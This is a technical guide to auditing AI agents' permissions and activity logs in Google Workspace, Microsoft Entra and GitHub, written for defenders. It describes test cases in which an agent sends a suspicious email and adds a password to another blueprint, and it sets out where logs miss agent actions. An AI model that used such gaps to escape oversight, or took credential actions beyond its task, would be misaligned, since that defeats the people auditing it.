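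Smith found that Google's classification of an application as an agent starts with a checkbox that developers tick when they register a client. This is the weak point, because an agent whose supplier leaves the box blank will look like any other application in the log until Google notices the breach of contract. After February, the mark will be good evidence that a client is an agent, but an unmarked client could still be one. KBY Technologies notes that Google's post also leaves open whether the rule covers agents that work through a browser.

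The Addendum covers one kind of use that no Google log can record. An assistant may index Ana's mail on its supplier's servers and answer later questions from that index without calling Gmail again. The OAuth log then shows many reads in March and none afterwards, although the assistant uses the contents daily. According to Smith, the Addendum lets Google limit retention of such indexes to 30 days and requires the supplier to delete Workspace data when the user disconnects. Revoking the grant stops new reads from Google, but the company has to ask the supplier whether it deleted the index.

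## Microsoft 365: delegated permissions, application permissions and agent identities

Microsoft 365 combines Outlook mail, SharePoint and OneDrive files, Teams and the Office programs. Microsoft's identity system, Entra, signs users in, issues tokens and stores most grants. Each customer has a separate area of Entra, called a tenant. Applications usually get data through Microsoft Graph, a single programming interface for mail, files, calendars and the staff directory.

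If Ana's company used Microsoft 365, its administrator could list every employee's grants with one query, whereas Google requires a call for each user. The list could still overstate access, because SharePoint and Exchange, the mail service, have their own limits that Entra does not show. It could also understate access, because an AI agent can have permissions that do not appear among its own grants.

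### Four records in Entra

An application registration is the developer's description of an application. It holds the client ID, the return addresses, the credentials and the permissions the developer expects to request. Ana's assistant, Inbox Helper, comes from an outside supplier, so its registration is in the supplier's tenant. Part of it might look like this (the IDs of applications and users in these samples are invented, and real records use codes for the permissions):

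```
appId:                   7c1e... (the client ID)
displayName:             Inbox Helper
signInAudience:          AzureADMultipleOrgs
requiredResourceAccess:  Microsoft Graph: Mail.Read, offline_access
```

Ana's company cannot open that record. It has a service principal instead, which represents the application within one organization. Entra normally creates the service principal when somebody in the organization first approves the application.

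```
id:                         b52f...
appId:                      7c1e...
displayName:                Inbox Helper
appOwnerOrganizationId:     the supplier's tenant
accountEnabled:             true
appRoleAssignmentRequired:  false
```

The owner field identifies the tenant that registered the application. Google's token record does not include this information. The field helps identify the supplier, unless the company registered the supplier's software itself. The admin center lists service principals under "Enterprise applications" and the company's own registrations under "App registrations". Someone who reviews only the registrations will miss every application registered by another tenant.

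When Ana consents, Entra stores a delegated grant, a record of the type oauth2PermissionGrant:

```
clientId:     b52f...
consentType:  Principal
principalId:  Ana's user ID
resourceId:   Microsoft Graph's service principal
scope:        Mail.Read offline_access
```

The clientId field holds the service principal's own ID, not the client ID. An administrator who searches the grants for the published client ID of a compromised product will therefore find nothing, even if half the company connected the product. The administrator first has to find the service principal whose appId matches the client ID, then search the grants for that service principal's id. The offline_access scope lets the assistant get a refresh token.

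"Principal" means that the grant covers one user. When an administrator approves an application for everyone, the type is "AllPrincipals" and principalId is empty. The number of records is therefore a poor guide to how many people a product affects. If 400 employees consent separately, there are 400 records, but an administrator's approval for all 2,000 creates only one, which also covers people who join later. If both kinds exist, deleting the organization-wide record leaves Ana's own grant in place.

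An application permission, Microsoft's term for a permission used in service access, has a record of the type appRoleAssignment. The overnight contract agent might have this one:

```
principalId:           e90a...
principalDisplayName:  Contract Summaries
resourceDisplayName:   Microsoft Graph
appRoleId:             810c84a8-4a9e-49e6-bf7d-12d183f40d01
createdDateTime:       2026-03-02T09:14:00Z
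```

The long code stands for Mail.Read. An auditor can look it up in the list of roles on Microsoft Graph's service principal. The record has a creation date, which the delegated grant lacks.

Staykov, in *Finding Out What Your AI Agents Actually Got*, gives a query for each permission type. The oauth2PermissionGrants query returns delegated grants for one application or, without a filter, for the whole tenant. The appRoleAssignments query returns the application permissions of one service principal. According to Microsoft's *List oauth2PermissionGrants (delegated permission grants)*, recent changes can take time to appear, and filtering by clientId keeps the delay short. An administrator who has just revoked a grant should therefore use that filter when checking that it is gone. Staykov also recommends saving a copy of the delegated grants each week, which helps to show when each grant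 was made, as saved tokens.list results do on Google.

### Who may approve a permission

The tenant's user consent settings determine whether Ana can connect the assistant herself. An administrator can block user consent, let users approve selected low-risk permissions for applications from verified publishers, or leave the policy to Microsoft. In mid-2025 Microsoft tightened the policy it manages so that, by default, employees need an administrator's approval before a third-party application can read their files and sites. A stricter setting affects only later consents, so a company that banned user consent last month may still have hundreds of earlier grants.

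Only an administrator can approve application permissions or organization-wide delegated permissions. A Cloud Application Administrator can approve the delegated permissions, but only a Privileged Role Administrator or a Global Administrator, the highest role, can approve an application permission for Microsoft Graph.

Employees who cannot consent themselves can usually send a request through Entra, if the company has turned on that workflow. Microsoft says the workflow does not work correctly for permissions that agent identities request, and that users should contact an administrator instead. The reason for such a grant may then be recorded only in an email or a chat.

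### Mail.Read as a delegated and as an application permission

Inbox Helper and the contract agent both have a permission named Mail.Read, and an export that shows only names would make them look alike.

| | Inbox Helper, delegated | Contract Summaries, application |
|---|---|---|
| Record | oauth2PermissionGrant | appRoleAssignment |
| Who can approve it | Ana, if the settings allow, or an administrator | An administrator |
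| Mail it can read | Ana's own mailbox | Every mailbox in the company |
| Where the token lists it | The "scp" field | The "roles" field |
| Sign-in log | User sign-ins | Service principal sign-ins |

The application version of Mail.Read lets the contract agent read 2,000 mailboxes here, even though its name lacks the "All" that ends many of Microsoft's broad permissions. That is about the same reach as domain-wide delegation for gmail.readonly would give it on Google. The delegated version gives the assistant less access than Ana has. For example, if she can open the purchasing team's shared mailbox, the assistant still needs a different scope, Mail.Read.Shared, to read it.

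An organization-wide delegated grant falls between the two. If an administrator approves Inbox Helper for everyone, it may read the mailbox of each employee who uses it, but it still needs a token for that employee, so it cannot open the chief executive's mailbox if the chief executive has never used it.

### Limits stored outside the grant

When an administrator approves the SharePoint permission Sites.Selected, the application does not yet have access to any site. Someone must then add it to particular sites, with a role such as read or write. SharePoint stores each of these grants with the site, so Entra shows the same entry whether the agent can open one site or fifty. An auditor who reads that entry as access to all of SharePoint will overstate the agent's reach. Finding out which sites it can open requires a script that checks each site for the application. Sites.Read.All lets the agent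 read every site, so it needs no site-by-site check.

Exchange has two ways to limit which mailboxes an application with application permissions can reach. The older one, an application access policy, ties the client ID to a group of mailboxes. The contract agent might keep its Mail.Read grant in Entra while the policy limits it to the purchasing department's 12 mailboxes. An auditor who checked only the grant would overcount the mailboxes the agent can reach by 1,988.

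Under the newer method, role-based access control for applications, Exchange gives the application a role over a set of mailboxes. This role adds to any permissions granted in Entra. If an administrator gives the agent a role over 12 mailboxes but forgets to remove Mail.Read in Entra, the agent can still read all 2,000 mailboxes. If the administrator does remove it, Entra shows no mail permission, even though the agent reads mail every night. An administrator can test one application against one mailbox with Exchange's Test-ServicePrincipalAuthorization command, but the result leaves out permissions granted in Entra, so the auditor needs to check both Exchange and Entra.

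Two fields on the service principal also limit an application. When accountEnabled is false, Entra issues it no new tokens, though its grants remain on the list. When appRoleAssignmentRequired is true, only users the company has assigned to the application can get a token for it, so a grant that covers all users may be usable by only a team of six.

Conditional Access, Entra's set of rules about when it will issue a token, is harder to rely on as a limit on agents. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a clarification that a policy aimed at agent identities does not apply when an agent acts for a signed-in user, because Entra evaluates the user instead. A rule that blocks all agent identities would therefore not block an assistant like Ana's. Conditional Access for agents also requires a paid licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's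 product for managing agents.

### Entra Agent ID

An ordinary service principal does not show whether its application contains an AI model. Microsoft built Entra Agent ID to give agents identities of their own. Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May.

The company starts with a blueprint, which is a template for one kind of agent and resembles an application registration. A blueprint principal represents the blueprint in one tenant. The company then creates an agent identity from the blueprint for each agent. Entra treats an agent identity as a special type of service principal, so the queries for grants also work on it. If Ana's company rebuilt the contract agent this way, it might have one blueprint and an agent identity for each of eight departments.

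Agent identities have no passwords or certificates, so the blueprint signs in with its own credential and obtains tokens for them. Graeber points out in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* that someone who steals a blueprint's credential can therefore act as any of its agents. To determine who could use the legal department's agent, an auditor has to find out who holds the blueprint credential that all eight agents share.

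An agent can also have an agent user, an account that gives it a mailbox and access to Teams. According to Semperis, an identity-security company, an agent user can join security groups and get access through them as a person would. Colleagues could also share a folder with it. A list of the agent's OAuth grants therefore shows only part of what it can reach.

Nair (2026) reports in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* that from 4 November employees without an administrator role can register blueprints by default. In the same rollout, Microsoft stopped automatically giving every blueprint principal permission to create agent identities, so an administrator now has to grant it. A new blueprint from an unknown employee is therefore worth asking about, but it has no access to company data until someone approves that access.

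#### Permissions that agents may not hold

Microsoft blocks some permissions for agent identities, even if an administrator wants to approve them. Microsoft's examples include User.ReadWrite.All, which allows full control of user accounts, and Application.ReadWrite.All, which allows management of all applications. Compass Security (2026) also lists the application permission Chat.Read.All, which would let an agent read every Teams chat. Microsoft also bars agent identities from the Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator roles.

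Despite these bans, an agent may still hold roles such as Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Global Reader. Microsoft used to forbid custom roles for agents, but EntraDiff found that Microsoft's documentation now permits them. Microsoft says it blocks privileged administrator roles for agent users. Semperis tried to assign them all 32 roles that Entra marks as privileged and succeeded with three: Global Reader, Security Reader and AI Administrator. An auditor should look up each agent's actual roles and not infer them from the published limits.

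The bans also apply only to software that Entra recognizes as an agent. A developer blocked from using a permission could register the same agent as an ordinary application and ask an administrator to approve the permission for that application. Microsoft warns that disabling agent identities altogether may similarly push teams towards less transparent application identities.

#### Permissions inherited from a blueprint

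An administrator can approve a permission once, on the blueprint principal, and have it apply to every agent made from the blueprint. Agents inherit the permission only if the blueprint also lists the service concerned, such as Microsoft Graph, as one whose permissions they may inherit.

For an agent identity $a$ made from blueprint $b$, the permissions in its token are

$$P_a = D_a \cup (G_b \cap I_b)$$

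where $D_a$ contains the permissions granted directly to the agent, $G_b$ those granted to the blueprint principal, and $I_b$ those the blueprint lets its agents inherit. The formula applies separately to delegated and application permissions, because a blueprint can pass on one kind and not the other. Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* shows the record that controls this. In shortened form, a blueprint that passes on only delegated permissions for Microsoft Graph has:

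```
resourceAppId:      00000003-0000-0000-c000-000000000000
inheritableScopes:  allAllowed
inheritableRoles:   none
```

"allAllowed" covers every delegated Microsoft Graph permission that an administrator has granted to this blueprint principal or grants to it later, not every permission that Graph offers. Suppose the eight contract agents have no direct grants, and in June an administrator grants Files.Read.All to the blueprint principal because the legal department's agent needs it. All eight agents receive the permission with their next tokens. A query for each agent's own grants returns nothing both before and after the change.

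The developer, not the customer's administrator, controls the list of inheritable services. So it seems a supplier could give its agents more access without new consent, by adding a service whose permissions the customer had already granted to the blueprint principal. For agents from outside suppliers, an auditor should treat everything in $G_b$ as access the agents might get.

Microsoft and Semperis disagree about where inherited permissions are visible. According to Microsoft, neither the admin center nor Microsoft Graph shows them on the agent identity, and only the token contains them. Semperis found them in two fields, `inheritedAppRoleAssignments` and `inheritedOauth2PermissionGrants`, in Graph's beta version but not in version 1.0. Semperis examined the API itself, so its account is probably more current. But audit tools often avoid beta APIs, and a tool built on version 1.0 will miss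 these permissions without reporting an error. The safest method is to query the blueprint principal's grants as well, then compare the result with a token or a recent log entry.

### Agents that Entra lists as ordinary applications

Many agents still run as ordinary service principals. The largest identifiable group comes from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little programming. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio began creating agent identities for all new agents on 18 March 2026, but organizations could opt out. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that they no longer can, and that Microsoft's pages disagree on whether the opt-out ended in May or July. An agent built in spring 2026 may therefore have either an agent identity or an ordinary service principal.

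Older agents are moving to agent identities. According to a Microsoft notice cited by EntraDiff, customers could migrate agents themselves from 24 August 2026, and automatic migration began in September. Until an agent has migrated, the most reliable way to find it is by the tag "AgentCreatedBy:CopilotStudio" on its service principal. An agent keeps its identifier after migration, so a search by ID should find its older log entries, but a filter for agents probably finds only the newer ones.

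Some agents built in Azure AI Foundry before Agent ID existed also have ordinary service principals. An outside product like Inbox Helper most likely has one too, unless its supplier has adopted Agent ID. Agents made with Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, have no identity in Entra. According to Petri's *The Agents Entra Can’t See*, the greatest danger is agents that work through an employee's own identity on a trusted device, because nothing in Entra marks them as agents.

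Copilot Studio agents pose another difficulty even after migration, because they reach mail and files through Power Platform connectors, which Microsoft runs between the agent and the data. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, an agent identity shows connector permissions, such as Operations.Execute.All on a calendar connector, rather than permissions such as Mail.Read. Operations.Execute.All covers every operation the connector offers. The older service principals have no data permissions, and custom connectors and MCP servers add none even to the new identities. An empty permissions page is therefore normal for a Copilot Studio agent that reads mail every day. The auditor has to check Power Platform to see which connectors the agent uses and whose account each one signs in with.

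### What each log records

Entra keeps separate sign-in logs for users who sign in themselves, applications that get tokens on a user's behalf, service principals, and managed identities (Azure accounts whose credentials Microsoft handles). Agents can appear in any of these four logs. Three other logs record what happens before and after Entra issues a token.

| Log | What it records | On by default | Licence | How long it lasts |
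|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sign-in logs | Entra issued or refused a token | Yes | Any edition | 7 days on the free edition, 30 with Entra ID P1 or P2 |
| Directory audit log | Changes in Entra, such as new grants | Yes | Any edition | The same |
| Microsoft Graph activity log | Each request to Microsoft Graph | No | P1 or P2, plus storage | As long as the company stores it |
| Purview audit log | Operations on messages, files and other items | Yes, for most business customers | Most business plans | 180 days, or a year for the main services with E5 |

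The short retention of Entra logs matters most for consent, because a delegated grant has no date and the audit entry that shows when consent was given is deleted after a month unless the company exports it. The Graph activity log only records requests made after the company turns it on, so turning it on during an investigation won't recover earlier ones.

#### An email sent for a user

Graeber, who works at the security company Red Canary, published raw log entries from a test in May 2026 in which an agent sent a suspicious email for a user. The earliest entry, in the directory audit log, shows that at 15:06:23 the user consented to a permission named access_agent, which lets an agent created from the blueprint act for that user. The entry contains nothing about mail, and its consent type is AllPrincipals, which means the user, a Global Administrator according to the Graph log, approved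 the permission for the whole tenant.

Entra issued a token at 15:26:45 and logged it under non-interactive user sign-ins, because the agent was acting for a user who took no part at that moment. The entry lists the user, the agent's name, Microsoft Graph as the resource, and the scopes, which include Mail.Send and Mail.ReadWrite. It also marks multi-factor authentication as complete, but that status came from an earlier token and doesn't show that the user was present when Entra issued this one.

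The email was sent at 15:27:05. The Graph activity log shows a POST request to the sendMail endpoint, the response code and the IP address the request came from, but not the recipient. Purview recorded the email as a "Send" operation in Exchange, with the agent's ID, the user, the recipient and the subject "Here is your invoice". The entry also shows that Exchange did not save a copy in the user's Sent Items folder, so the user could easily have missed the message.

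Graeber could reliably join the three entries because they share a token ID, and the Graph and Purview entries also share a request ID. Matching them by time or IP address would have been less reliable. The Purview entry gives an IP address that belongs to Microsoft, while the Graph entry has the real one. The token's issue time is exactly five minutes before the sign-in entry's, perhaps to allow for differences between clocks.

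#### A change made by an agent on its own

In another of Graeber's tests, an agent with no user added a password to a blueprint that was not its own. In the service principal log, one entry records the agent's own blueprint signing in with a secret at 17:39:27, and another records the agent receiving a token at 17:39:28. The two user logs should have no entry, because the agent was not acting for anyone.

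The directory audit log is the main record here because the agent changed something in Entra, not a message or a file. The log's entry at 17:42:24 includes the agent's name, the blueprint and the new password's ID, but no IP address. It also lists the actor type as "notAgentic". Microsoft documents that value as meaning an identity that isn't an agent, so the entry was wrong. Agent ID was still in preview in May, and the field may work better now. A company can check by having a known agent make a harmless change and looking at the resulting entry.

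The audit entry also has no token ID, so Graeber matched it to a Graph request by time and agent. Graeber warns that matching without a shared ID is always error-prone, and this match is doubtful. The request is 59 seconds older than the audit entry, and its address contains the ID of the agent's own blueprint, whereas the entry concerns a different blueprint. The two records may belong to separate calls, in which case the agent also added a password to its own blueprint.

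### A token and a message read

A sign-in entry records that Entra issued a token, but not what the agent read with it, because the agent requests data from Microsoft Graph rather than from Entra. If Ana's assistant gets a token at nine o'clock, the sign-in log has the same single entry whether the assistant reads no messages in the next hour or 2,000. Tokens for applications that support continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours, so one entry may cover a whole day's reading. The resource listed in the entry doesn't show which kind of data the agent read either, because "Microsoft Graph" covers mail, files and calendars.

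Staykov's query of the sign-in log shows the services for which agents obtained tokens. It searches only the non-interactive user log, so it leaves out agents that act on their own. Staykov therefore overstates its coverage by describing it as a way to see the resources that every agent in the tenant has touched.

The Microsoft Graph activity log records the address of each request. The address includes the message's ID when an application requests a single message, but it does not identify any messages when the application requests the latest fifty. The log also does not distinguish agents from other applications, so the auditor has to join it to the sign-in log to do that. It covers only Microsoft Graph and omits requests that an application sends directly to Exchange or SharePoint.

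To see which messages were read, the auditor needs Purview. Exchange records an operation called MailItemsAccessed whenever mail is read, including through Graph, and the entry lists the messages. These entries can show which of Ana's messages the assistant read, which Google's logs may not. Microsoft once reserved them for its most expensive plans but now includes them in standard auditing. If a mailbox produces more than 1,000 entries for individual messages within 24 hours, Exchange stops recording them for a day, so the log could cover only the start of a bulk theft. For files, Purview records operations such as FileAccessed and FileDownloaded.

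Staykov's most useful proposal is to compare what agents were granted with what they used, and to revoke the rest. Sign-in data supports this comparison only for whole services. If Inbox Helper has both Mail.Read and Files.Read but never opens a file, Microsoft Graph still counts as used. Staykov suggests a finer comparison based on the scopes in the Graph activity log, but that field lists every scope in the token, not just the one the request needed. In Graeber's test, the log entry for a request that sent one email also listed permissions to read groups and change mailbox settings, so the comparison would count both as used. To find the permissions an agent doesn't need, the auditor has to use each request's address and method to work out which permission it required.

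## GitHub: OAuth apps, GitHub Apps and personal tokens used by coding agents

GitHub stores software in repositories, which hold a project's files and their change history. A company groups its repositories under an organization, and a large company may group several organizations under an enterprise. A coding agent usually clones (copies) a repository, edits the files and pushes (sends) the changes back. It may then open a pull request, which is a request for someone to review and accept the changes.

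Ben, a developer at Ana's company, can open 120 private repositories and wants a coding agent to work on three of them. He can give it access with any of eight kinds of credential, some of which don't involve OAuth. His choice affects how many repositories the agent can open and whose name appears in the log.

### The credentials an agent may hold

An OAuth app works like Ana's mail assistant. Ben approves some scopes, and the app receives a token to act for him. A GitHub App can also act for Ben through OAuth, but someone must first install it, choose its repositories and accept a list of detailed permissions. Once installed, it can also act under its own identity, which is service access.

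A personal access token is a credential that Ben generates and pastes into a tool. Classic tokens are limited by scopes, while the newer fine-grained tokens are limited to chosen repositories and more detailed permissions. An SSH key is a pair of files that lets Ben prove his identity without a password when he uses Git, the software that copies and sends code. A deploy key is an SSH key that belongs to a repository instead of a person. GitHub also creates a GITHUB_TOKEN for each job in GitHub Actions, its service for running tests and other automated workflows.

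The table follows GitHub's reference on credential types. Most tokens start with a prefix that indicates their type, which helps an auditor identify a token found in an agent's settings file.

| Credential and prefix | Whose rights limit it | Private repositories it can open | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth app token, gho_ | The user's, within its scopes | All that the user can open | Until revoked or unused for a year |
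| GitHub App acting for a user, ghu_ | The user's, within the app's permissions | Those in the installation that the user can also open | 8 hours, or 6 months for its refresh token (ghr_) |
| GitHub App acting as itself, ghs_ | The app's own permissions | Those in the installation | 1 hour |
| Classic personal token, ghp_ | The user's, within its scopes | All that the user can open | Until revoked or unused for a year |
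| Fine-grained personal token, github_pat_ | The user's, within its permissions | Those the user selected | Up to a year, or no expiry date |
| User SSH key | The user's | All that the user can open | Until deleted or unused for a year |
| Deploy key | The key's own setting | One | Until deleted |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Permissions set for the workflow | The one that contains the workflow | One job |

An auditor who holds an OAuth app token or a classic personal access token can find its scopes by making one API request with it and reading the X-OAuth-Scopes header in GitHub's response. The list may be shorter than the one the app requested, because GitHub drops any scope that another already includes, and users can reduce a token's scopes even after approving the app.

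The next table shows where to find each credential. It refers to single sign-on (SSO), which means that employees access the organization through the company's own sign-in system.

| Credential | User | Organization owner | Enterprise owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth app token | Authorized OAuth apps page | The approved app, without individual tokens | No individual tokens |
| GitHub App acting for a user | Authorized GitHub Apps page | The installed app, without each user's authorization | The same, through each organization |
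| GitHub App acting as itself | No personal page | Installed GitHub Apps page | The same, through each organization |
| Classic personal token | Token settings | Its SSO authorization, if the company enforces SSO | The same |
| Fine-grained personal token | Token settings | Each token with access to the organization | Through each organization |
| User SSH key | SSH and GPG keys page | Its SSO authorization, if the company enforces SSO | The same |
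| Deploy key | Repository settings, for its administrators | The same settings | Through each organization |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Workflow runs, without a list of tokens | The same | The same |

An owner who exports the list of SSO authorizations could miss every coding agent that connects as an app. Ben has to authorize a classic token or an SSH key for the organization himself, and owners can see and revoke that authorization. If he approves an OAuth app or a GitHub App to act for him while signed in through SSO, GitHub creates the authorization automatically. Neither Ben nor an administrator can see these automatic authorizations, and the API that lists the others omits them.

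In February 2026, GitHub introduced credential counts for enterprise owners (*Enterprise-wide credential management tools for incident response*, 2026), and in June it added a page where members can see counts of their own credentials (*Self-service credential revocation for incident response*, 2026). These counts can show that a member has four tokens, but not which of them an agent holds.

An agent that can run Git on a developer's laptop may not need a new credential, because it can use the SSH key or saved token that the developer already uses. GitHub then has no record of a grant to the agent, so the auditor has to ask the developer or inspect the laptop.

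### One hundred and twenty repositories, or three

Suppose the agent's supplier offers an OAuth app that requests the "repo" scope. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, this scope gives full access to public and private repositories, including the right to change code. It also covers collaborators, invitations and webhooks, which send automatic messages to another server when something happens in a repository. The agent may only need to read code, but GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* notes that OAuth scopes cannot limit source code access to reading. The user can't limit the app to particular repositories either.

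The agent still can't do more than Ben can. If he can change 80 of the 120 repositories and only read the other 40, the agent can read all 120 and change 80. Deleting a repository requires a separate scope, delete_repo. Adding or editing the workflow files that control GitHub Actions requires another, workflow, unless an identical file already exists at the same path on another branch.

The right to manage collaborators would let the agent, or a thief with its token, invite an outside account to a repository that Ben administers. That account would keep its access even after the agent's token was revoked. GitHub similarly warns that SSH keys created with a fine-grained personal token continue to work after an organization owner revokes the token.

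Suppose the supplier offers a GitHub App instead, and an organization owner installs it on the three private repositories with read access to their code. The agent can read all three but can't change any of them. If Ben loses access to one, the agent can open only the other two on his behalf, but it can still open all three under its own identity.

If Ben joins another team and can open 30 more repositories, the OAuth app can open 150 without any change to its grant. The GitHub App stays at three until someone adds a repository to the installation, and GitHub logs that addition by name in an `integration_installation.repositories_added` event. Removals, suspensions and changes to the app's permissions have their own events. An auditor can work backwards from today's installation through these events to find what the app could open on any earlier date the log covers. Google's token list and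 Microsoft's Entra grants don't record the equivalent changes for `drive.file` and `Sites.Selected`.

A GitHub App can still have broad access, because the person who installs it can choose all repositories. The auditor should check the `repository_selection` field. According to GitHub, the app also stays installed when that person leaves the company, and GitHub recommends using apps to keep automations running. The offboarding checklist therefore needs a separate line for installed apps.

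### What organization approval leaves out

An organization can require an owner's approval before an OAuth app gets access to its private resources. According to GitHub's *About OAuth app access restrictions*, this requirement is on by default for new organizations. When a member requests approval for an app, GitHub notifies the owners, who approve or deny it. In an organization without this requirement, any OAuth app that a member authorizes can access private resources immediately.

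Suppose 100 of Ben's 120 private repositories belong to his employer's organization, and the other 20 are his own or belong to organizations without restrictions. If he authorizes the app before his employer approves it, the agent can open those 20 and whatever his employer has made public. After approval, it can open all 120. GitHub doesn't let the organization's owners approve an OAuth app for only some repositories. Their approval also isn't specific to Ben, so it applies to colleagues who authorize the same app later.

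The owners cannot see what the app does in the other 20 repositories, even though some may contain company code. GitHub applies the restrictions to private forks, which are copies made within GitHub and linked to the original. If Ben instead clones a company repository and pushes it to a new personal one, GitHub doesn't link the two, so the restrictions don't apply to the copy.

Requiring approval for OAuth apps doesn't control Ben's other credentials. If the owners deny the app, he may be able to generate a classic token with the "repo" scope and paste it into the same agent. Owners can prevent this with separate policies that ban classic tokens and require approval for fine-grained ones. Some OAuth apps that GitHub classes as privileged can also access organization data despite the restrictions.

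By default, a repository administrator can install a GitHub App on that repository without an organization owner's approval if the app doesn't request permissions over the organization or over repository administration. An outside contractor with administrator rights on one repository could therefore give an agent write access to that repository's code. The owners would find the app on the installations page only after it was installed.

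If an organization turns the restrictions off and later turns them back on, the apps it had previously approved automatically regain access. Owners who assume the earlier approvals were cleared need to review them.

When Ben authorizes an app, GitHub records it in his personal security log, which his employer normally can't read. The exception is an enterprise with Enterprise Managed Users, where the company creates and controls the accounts. That enterprise's audit log also includes users' events, according to GitHub's *Événements du journal d’audit pour votre entreprise*, which lists the log's events and their fields.

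### The fields that identify a token

GitHub's audit log shows how a user or application authenticated for an action outside GitHub's website. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains three fields: hashed_token identifies the token, programmatic_access_type gives the credential type, and token_scopes lists the token's scopes, if it has any. Many events also have oauth_application_id, which identifies the OAuth app. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* includes the same token fields, so organizations without an enterprise account can use them too.

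A hash is a string calculated from the token that cannot be turned back into it, so the log can identify a token without containing a usable copy. An auditor who has found a leaked token can calculate its SHA-256 hash and search the log for that value.

A search for a token's hash can fail if the hash is in the wrong format. GitHub's instructions for macOS and Linux produce a base64 hash, which is the format used in the example search. The PowerShell script on the same page produces a hexadecimal hash, and searching for that would probably find nothing. Before concluding that nobody used a leaked token, the auditor should test the method on a token known to be active.

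Searching for one hash may also find only part of an app's activity, because an OAuth app can hold up to ten tokens for the same user and scopes. Searching for the app's ID is a better way to find everything it did, where the events include that field.

The field is missing from the event for API requests, api.request. Such an entry for Ben's agent might include the following (the values are invented):

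```
action:                    api.request
actor:                     ben
programmatic_access_type:  OAuth access token
hashed_token:              EXAMPLE-HASH
token_scopes:              repo
request_method:            GET
url_path:                  /orgs/example-company/repos
status_code:               200
user_agent:                example-agent/2.1
```

This shows that something used Ben's token to list the company's repositories. To identify the app, the auditor has to find another event with the same token hash and an application ID. The user_agent field is only a hint, because the software making the request can set it to anything. As in Microsoft's Graph log, the scopes are those the token carried and don't show which one the request needed.

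### Clones, API requests and how long their records last

GitHub keeps ordinary audit events, such as changes to settings and app installations, for a different period than Git events. According to GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*, Git events cover clones, pulls and pushes, and do not appear in the on-screen log.

| Record | How to get it | Plan or setting | How long it lasts |
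|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit events | On screen or by export | Organization or enterprise | 180 days |
| Git events | Export, REST API or streaming | GitHub Enterprise Cloud | 7 days at GitHub |
| API requests | Streaming only | Enterprise, with API request events turned on | As long as the company stores them |
| Copilot requests and responses | Streaming | Preview, for some enterprises | As long as the company stores them |

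The two retention periods come from GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, which adds that the screen shows only the last three months unless the user enters a date range. On Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines, logs last indefinitely unless an owner sets a limit (Enterprise Server edition of the same page). Organizations on cheaper plans can see that someone installed an app but can't get Git events, which are available only to Enterprise Cloud customers, according to GitHub's *Audit Log Git events and REST API are generally available* (2021).

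GitHub keeps clone entries for only seven days, although they are the most important record. A clone normally copies all of a repository's files and their history, so a single entry can prove that someone took the whole project. If Ben's agent clones a repository on 1 March and the company becomes suspicious on 10 March, GitHub no longer has the entry. After cloning, the agent can read the files on its own machine without sending GitHub any further requests.

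Streaming solves the retention problem by sending events to storage that the company controls. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* says the stream covers activity only from the moment an enterprise owner turns it on. If an owner pauses the stream, GitHub buffers events for seven days, so a longer pause loses events. GitHub may also deliver the same event twice, so the auditor should remove duplicates before counting how many repositories an agent cloned.

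Capturing API requests requires a second setting, which still misses some of them. GitHub streams only requests to endpoints it considers relevant to security and, according to its *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025), leaves out requests to public repositories. An agent can read files by cloning the repository or by requesting them individually through the API, so an auditor who finds no clone should also check API requests. Because some requests aren't captured, finding none doesn't prove that the agent left the code unread.

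### Who made the commit

A commit is a saved set of changes with an author's name and a message. Git takes the author's name and email address from the local machine's settings, so an agent on a developer's laptop will normally commit under the developer's name. Anyone can change those settings to another person's name and address. A cryptographic signature is better evidence of who made a commit because it requires a private key, but an agent on the developer's laptop may be able to use that key too.

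GitHub's cloud agent, Copilot coding agent, makes each commit as Copilot and lists the person who assigned the task as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that the commit messages also include a link, labelled Agent-Logs-Url, to the record of the session. An auditor can follow the link to see why Copilot made a change. The co-author credit shows only who assigned the task, so that person is listed even if the change resulted from a hostile instruction Copilot read in a file.

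An auditor can check the commit against GitHub's audit log, because copying Copilot's name and an old link into a commit message by hand wouldn't create a matching log entry. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the filter "actor:Copilot" finds up to 180 days of Copilot's activity. Each entry has actor_is_agent set to true and includes the name of the person who started the action. If the action came from an agent session, the entry also includes the session's ID.

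GitHub can also stream the requests and responses between users and Copilot for some enterprises, though this feature is still in preview. Each record identifies the user and includes the text, which is truncated if the record would exceed 1 MB. GitHub has this information because it runs both the code platform and the agent. A company using an outside agent would have to ask that agent's supplier for it.

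How an outside agent appears depends on its credential. On the platform itself, the agent's actions look like Ben's own if it uses an OAuth app, a personal token or Ben's SSH key. If it uses a GitHub App, GitHub marks them as the app acting on Ben's behalf. If it goes through an MCP server, they appear under whatever credential that server presents. The actor_is_agent field doesn't reliably identify such agents, because GitHub has no reliable way to tell that software using Ben's token contains a model, and the api.request event doesn't include the field.

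Agents can also run inside a workflow. A notice listed on GitHub's *New pull requests dashboard is now generally available* announced that Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, can use the workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN, so nobody has to store a personal token for it. GitHub confines GITHUB_TOKEN to the workflow's own repository, which makes it much safer than Ben's classic token. The log then identifies the workflow, so the auditor has to read the workflow file and the run's output to learn that an agent did the work.

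The push is often better evidence than the commit of who made a change. Suppose a commit under Ben's name adds a suspicious line to the company's pricing software. The Git event for the push can show which credential was used, because GitHub began adding token hashes and credential types to these events in a test release (GitHub, *Authentication Metadata for Git Events*, 2023). If the push used a GitHub App's token, Ben probably didn't do it by hand. If it used his SSH key and the agent also uses that key, GitHub's records can't show which of them pushed.

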